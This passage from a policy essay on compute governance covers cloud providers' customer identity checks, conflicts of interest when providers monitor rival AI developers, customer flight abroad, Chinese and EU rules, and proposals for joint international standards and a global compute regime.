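The harder problem is that a provider may compete with the customer it monitors. Google sells computing to other AI developers and builds its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in leading developers. By 2026 Anthropic was renting a whole data centre from its competitor SpaceXAI. If providers had to watch for large training runs, SpaceXAI would have to watch for Anthropic's.

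A cloud provider already knows how many chips a developer rents from it and when the contract ends. The 2024 reports would have added the planned dates of each training run and the developer's security breaches over the past four years. A competitor could use the dates to time its own release and the breaches to frighten the developer's customers. The government can avoid most of this by asking the developer directly for the sensitive information and asking the provider only about chips and hours, much as Voci suggested.

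It is harder to ensure that a provider responds neutrally to a suspicious workload. A provider might hold an unclear signal against a rival but overlook the same signal from a company it has invested in. SpaceXAI would have a strong financial reason not to cut Anthropic off, which would also give it a reason to ignore a genuine violation. A regulator should therefore decide whether to stop a customer's training, except in an emergency. Heim and colleagues suggest going further by using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They point out that many industries have rules restricting how a platform's owner may compete on it.

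### Where customers would go

Voci predicted that identity checks would help foreign cloud companies, which generally don't verify their customers, and strengthen European politicians who wanted to exclude American providers. He also worried about Chinese providers that sell below cost in poorer countries. The Center for Democracy & Technology feared that customers would end up with less secure services.

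Small customers could leave easily, since hundreds of companies outside the United States rent out ordinary servers. Some could even have stayed with their American provider by signing up with a foreign subsidiary that the 2024 proposal did not cover.

Frontier developers have far fewer options for moving abroad than smaller customers do, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A foreign provider with enough chips for a large training run probably bought them from Nvidia, and the US government can attach conditions to those exports. The customers most likely to leave are therefore the smaller ones, which rules with a high threshold would exempt.

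Nobody has measured how many customers would leave because of an identity check, since the United States never completed the rule. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns export controls, which are much harsher. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips at home rented American chips in Southeast Asia rather than relying only on Chinese ones, as in ByteDance's 36,000-chip project in Malaysia. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Singapore's Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access. These customers must have valued American hardware highly to go abroad for it.

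The November 2026 rule was meant to close that route. The contracts delayed or cancelled in its first two weeks show that a licence requirement can drive customers away, or at least make them wait, but they don't show how many have left for good. If Chinese laboratories move training back to China, as SemiAnalysis expects, the result will be roughly what Egan and Heim predicted in 2023 for an outright ban.

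None of this is good evidence that a Brazilian or French developer would stop using an American cloud to avoid naming its owners. A developer would be more likely to leave if it feared that the US government might cut off its access. Allison and Triolo thought other governments might be wary of that power if it was unclear how Washington would decide to use it. A government that wants to keep foreign customers should therefore focus more on limiting its own power to stop the service than on shortening the identity checks.

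### What other countries require

China comes closest to the general identity check that the United States proposed. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud companies to obtain a customer's real identity and refuse service to anyone who won't give it. Voci's claim about foreign providers was therefore too broad. A customer who moved to a Chinese cloud to avoid identity checks might face them there too. The customer might also be affected by a 2017 law, cited by Heim and colleagues, that requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to.

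The Chinese law has no computing threshold and is aimed at fraud. It doesn't require cloud companies to measure their customers' training runs or report the largest ones.

The EU puts its AI duties on the companies that supply models. It requires domain-name registrars to verify who registers an address and online marketplaces to verify their traders, but neither duty covers renting out AI chips. The UK also appears to have no general duty for cloud companies to find out who is renting their chips. This is consistent with Ansari's finding that the EU and the UK both relied on companies' own figures in April 2026.

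### Joint standards

If several governments adopted the same rules, customers would gain less by moving abroad. The Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess one another, can't fine a country that falls short of its banking standards. But when it lists such a country, banks elsewhere treat customers from there as riskier, which raises the cost of doing business across the country.

A similar body for computing could use access to chips in the same way. Exporters would ask more questions about shipments to a listed country, and cloud companies in countries that met the standard would get chips with less delay. The United States already threatens new restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule, but it alone decides which countries those are. A joint body would give Malaysia or Brazil a published standard to meet, though the United States would have to accept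 that the body might pass a country over US objections.

Governments would also have to agree on who receives the reports. There are two main proposals, which would treat the Paris developer with an American cloud provider differently:

| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What the American provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | The provider | The French government | Sends the report to Paris instead of Washington |
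| Allison and Triolo | The developer | The French government | Confirms that the developer has reported |

In both cases, the French government could share selected information with the US government under an agreement. Allison and Triolo's version gives the American provider less sensitive information and avoids most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. It also depends more on the French government, which might be reluctant to press a national champion for details. Heim and colleagues' version gives the French government a source other than the developer, but the provider would still need a lawful way to hand over the records.

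Neither proposal deals with customers from countries outside the agreement. China is the most important of these countries, and in 2024 Allison and Triolo thought it was more likely to join a multilateral scheme than one designed in Washington. The United States has since restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries, so China now has less reason to believe that a shared register of large customers would be used only for safety.

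*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger system that could halt the training of very powerful models anywhere. Its KYC rules would require providers to check the identity, intentions and computing use of anyone who wanted large-scale access, and only approved users would get that access. A registry would track chips from the factory onwards, and an international body modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear material and chemical weapons could coordinate declarations and inspections.

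This plan would leave customers nowhere to move if every important country joined, but it would require far more of governments than sharing reports does. The United States and China would have to let outsiders inspect an industry they consider vital to their security. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that governments are ready for this. They concede that developers could get around limits on individual chips by splitting up a training run, so inspectors would have to combine records from different data centres and countries.
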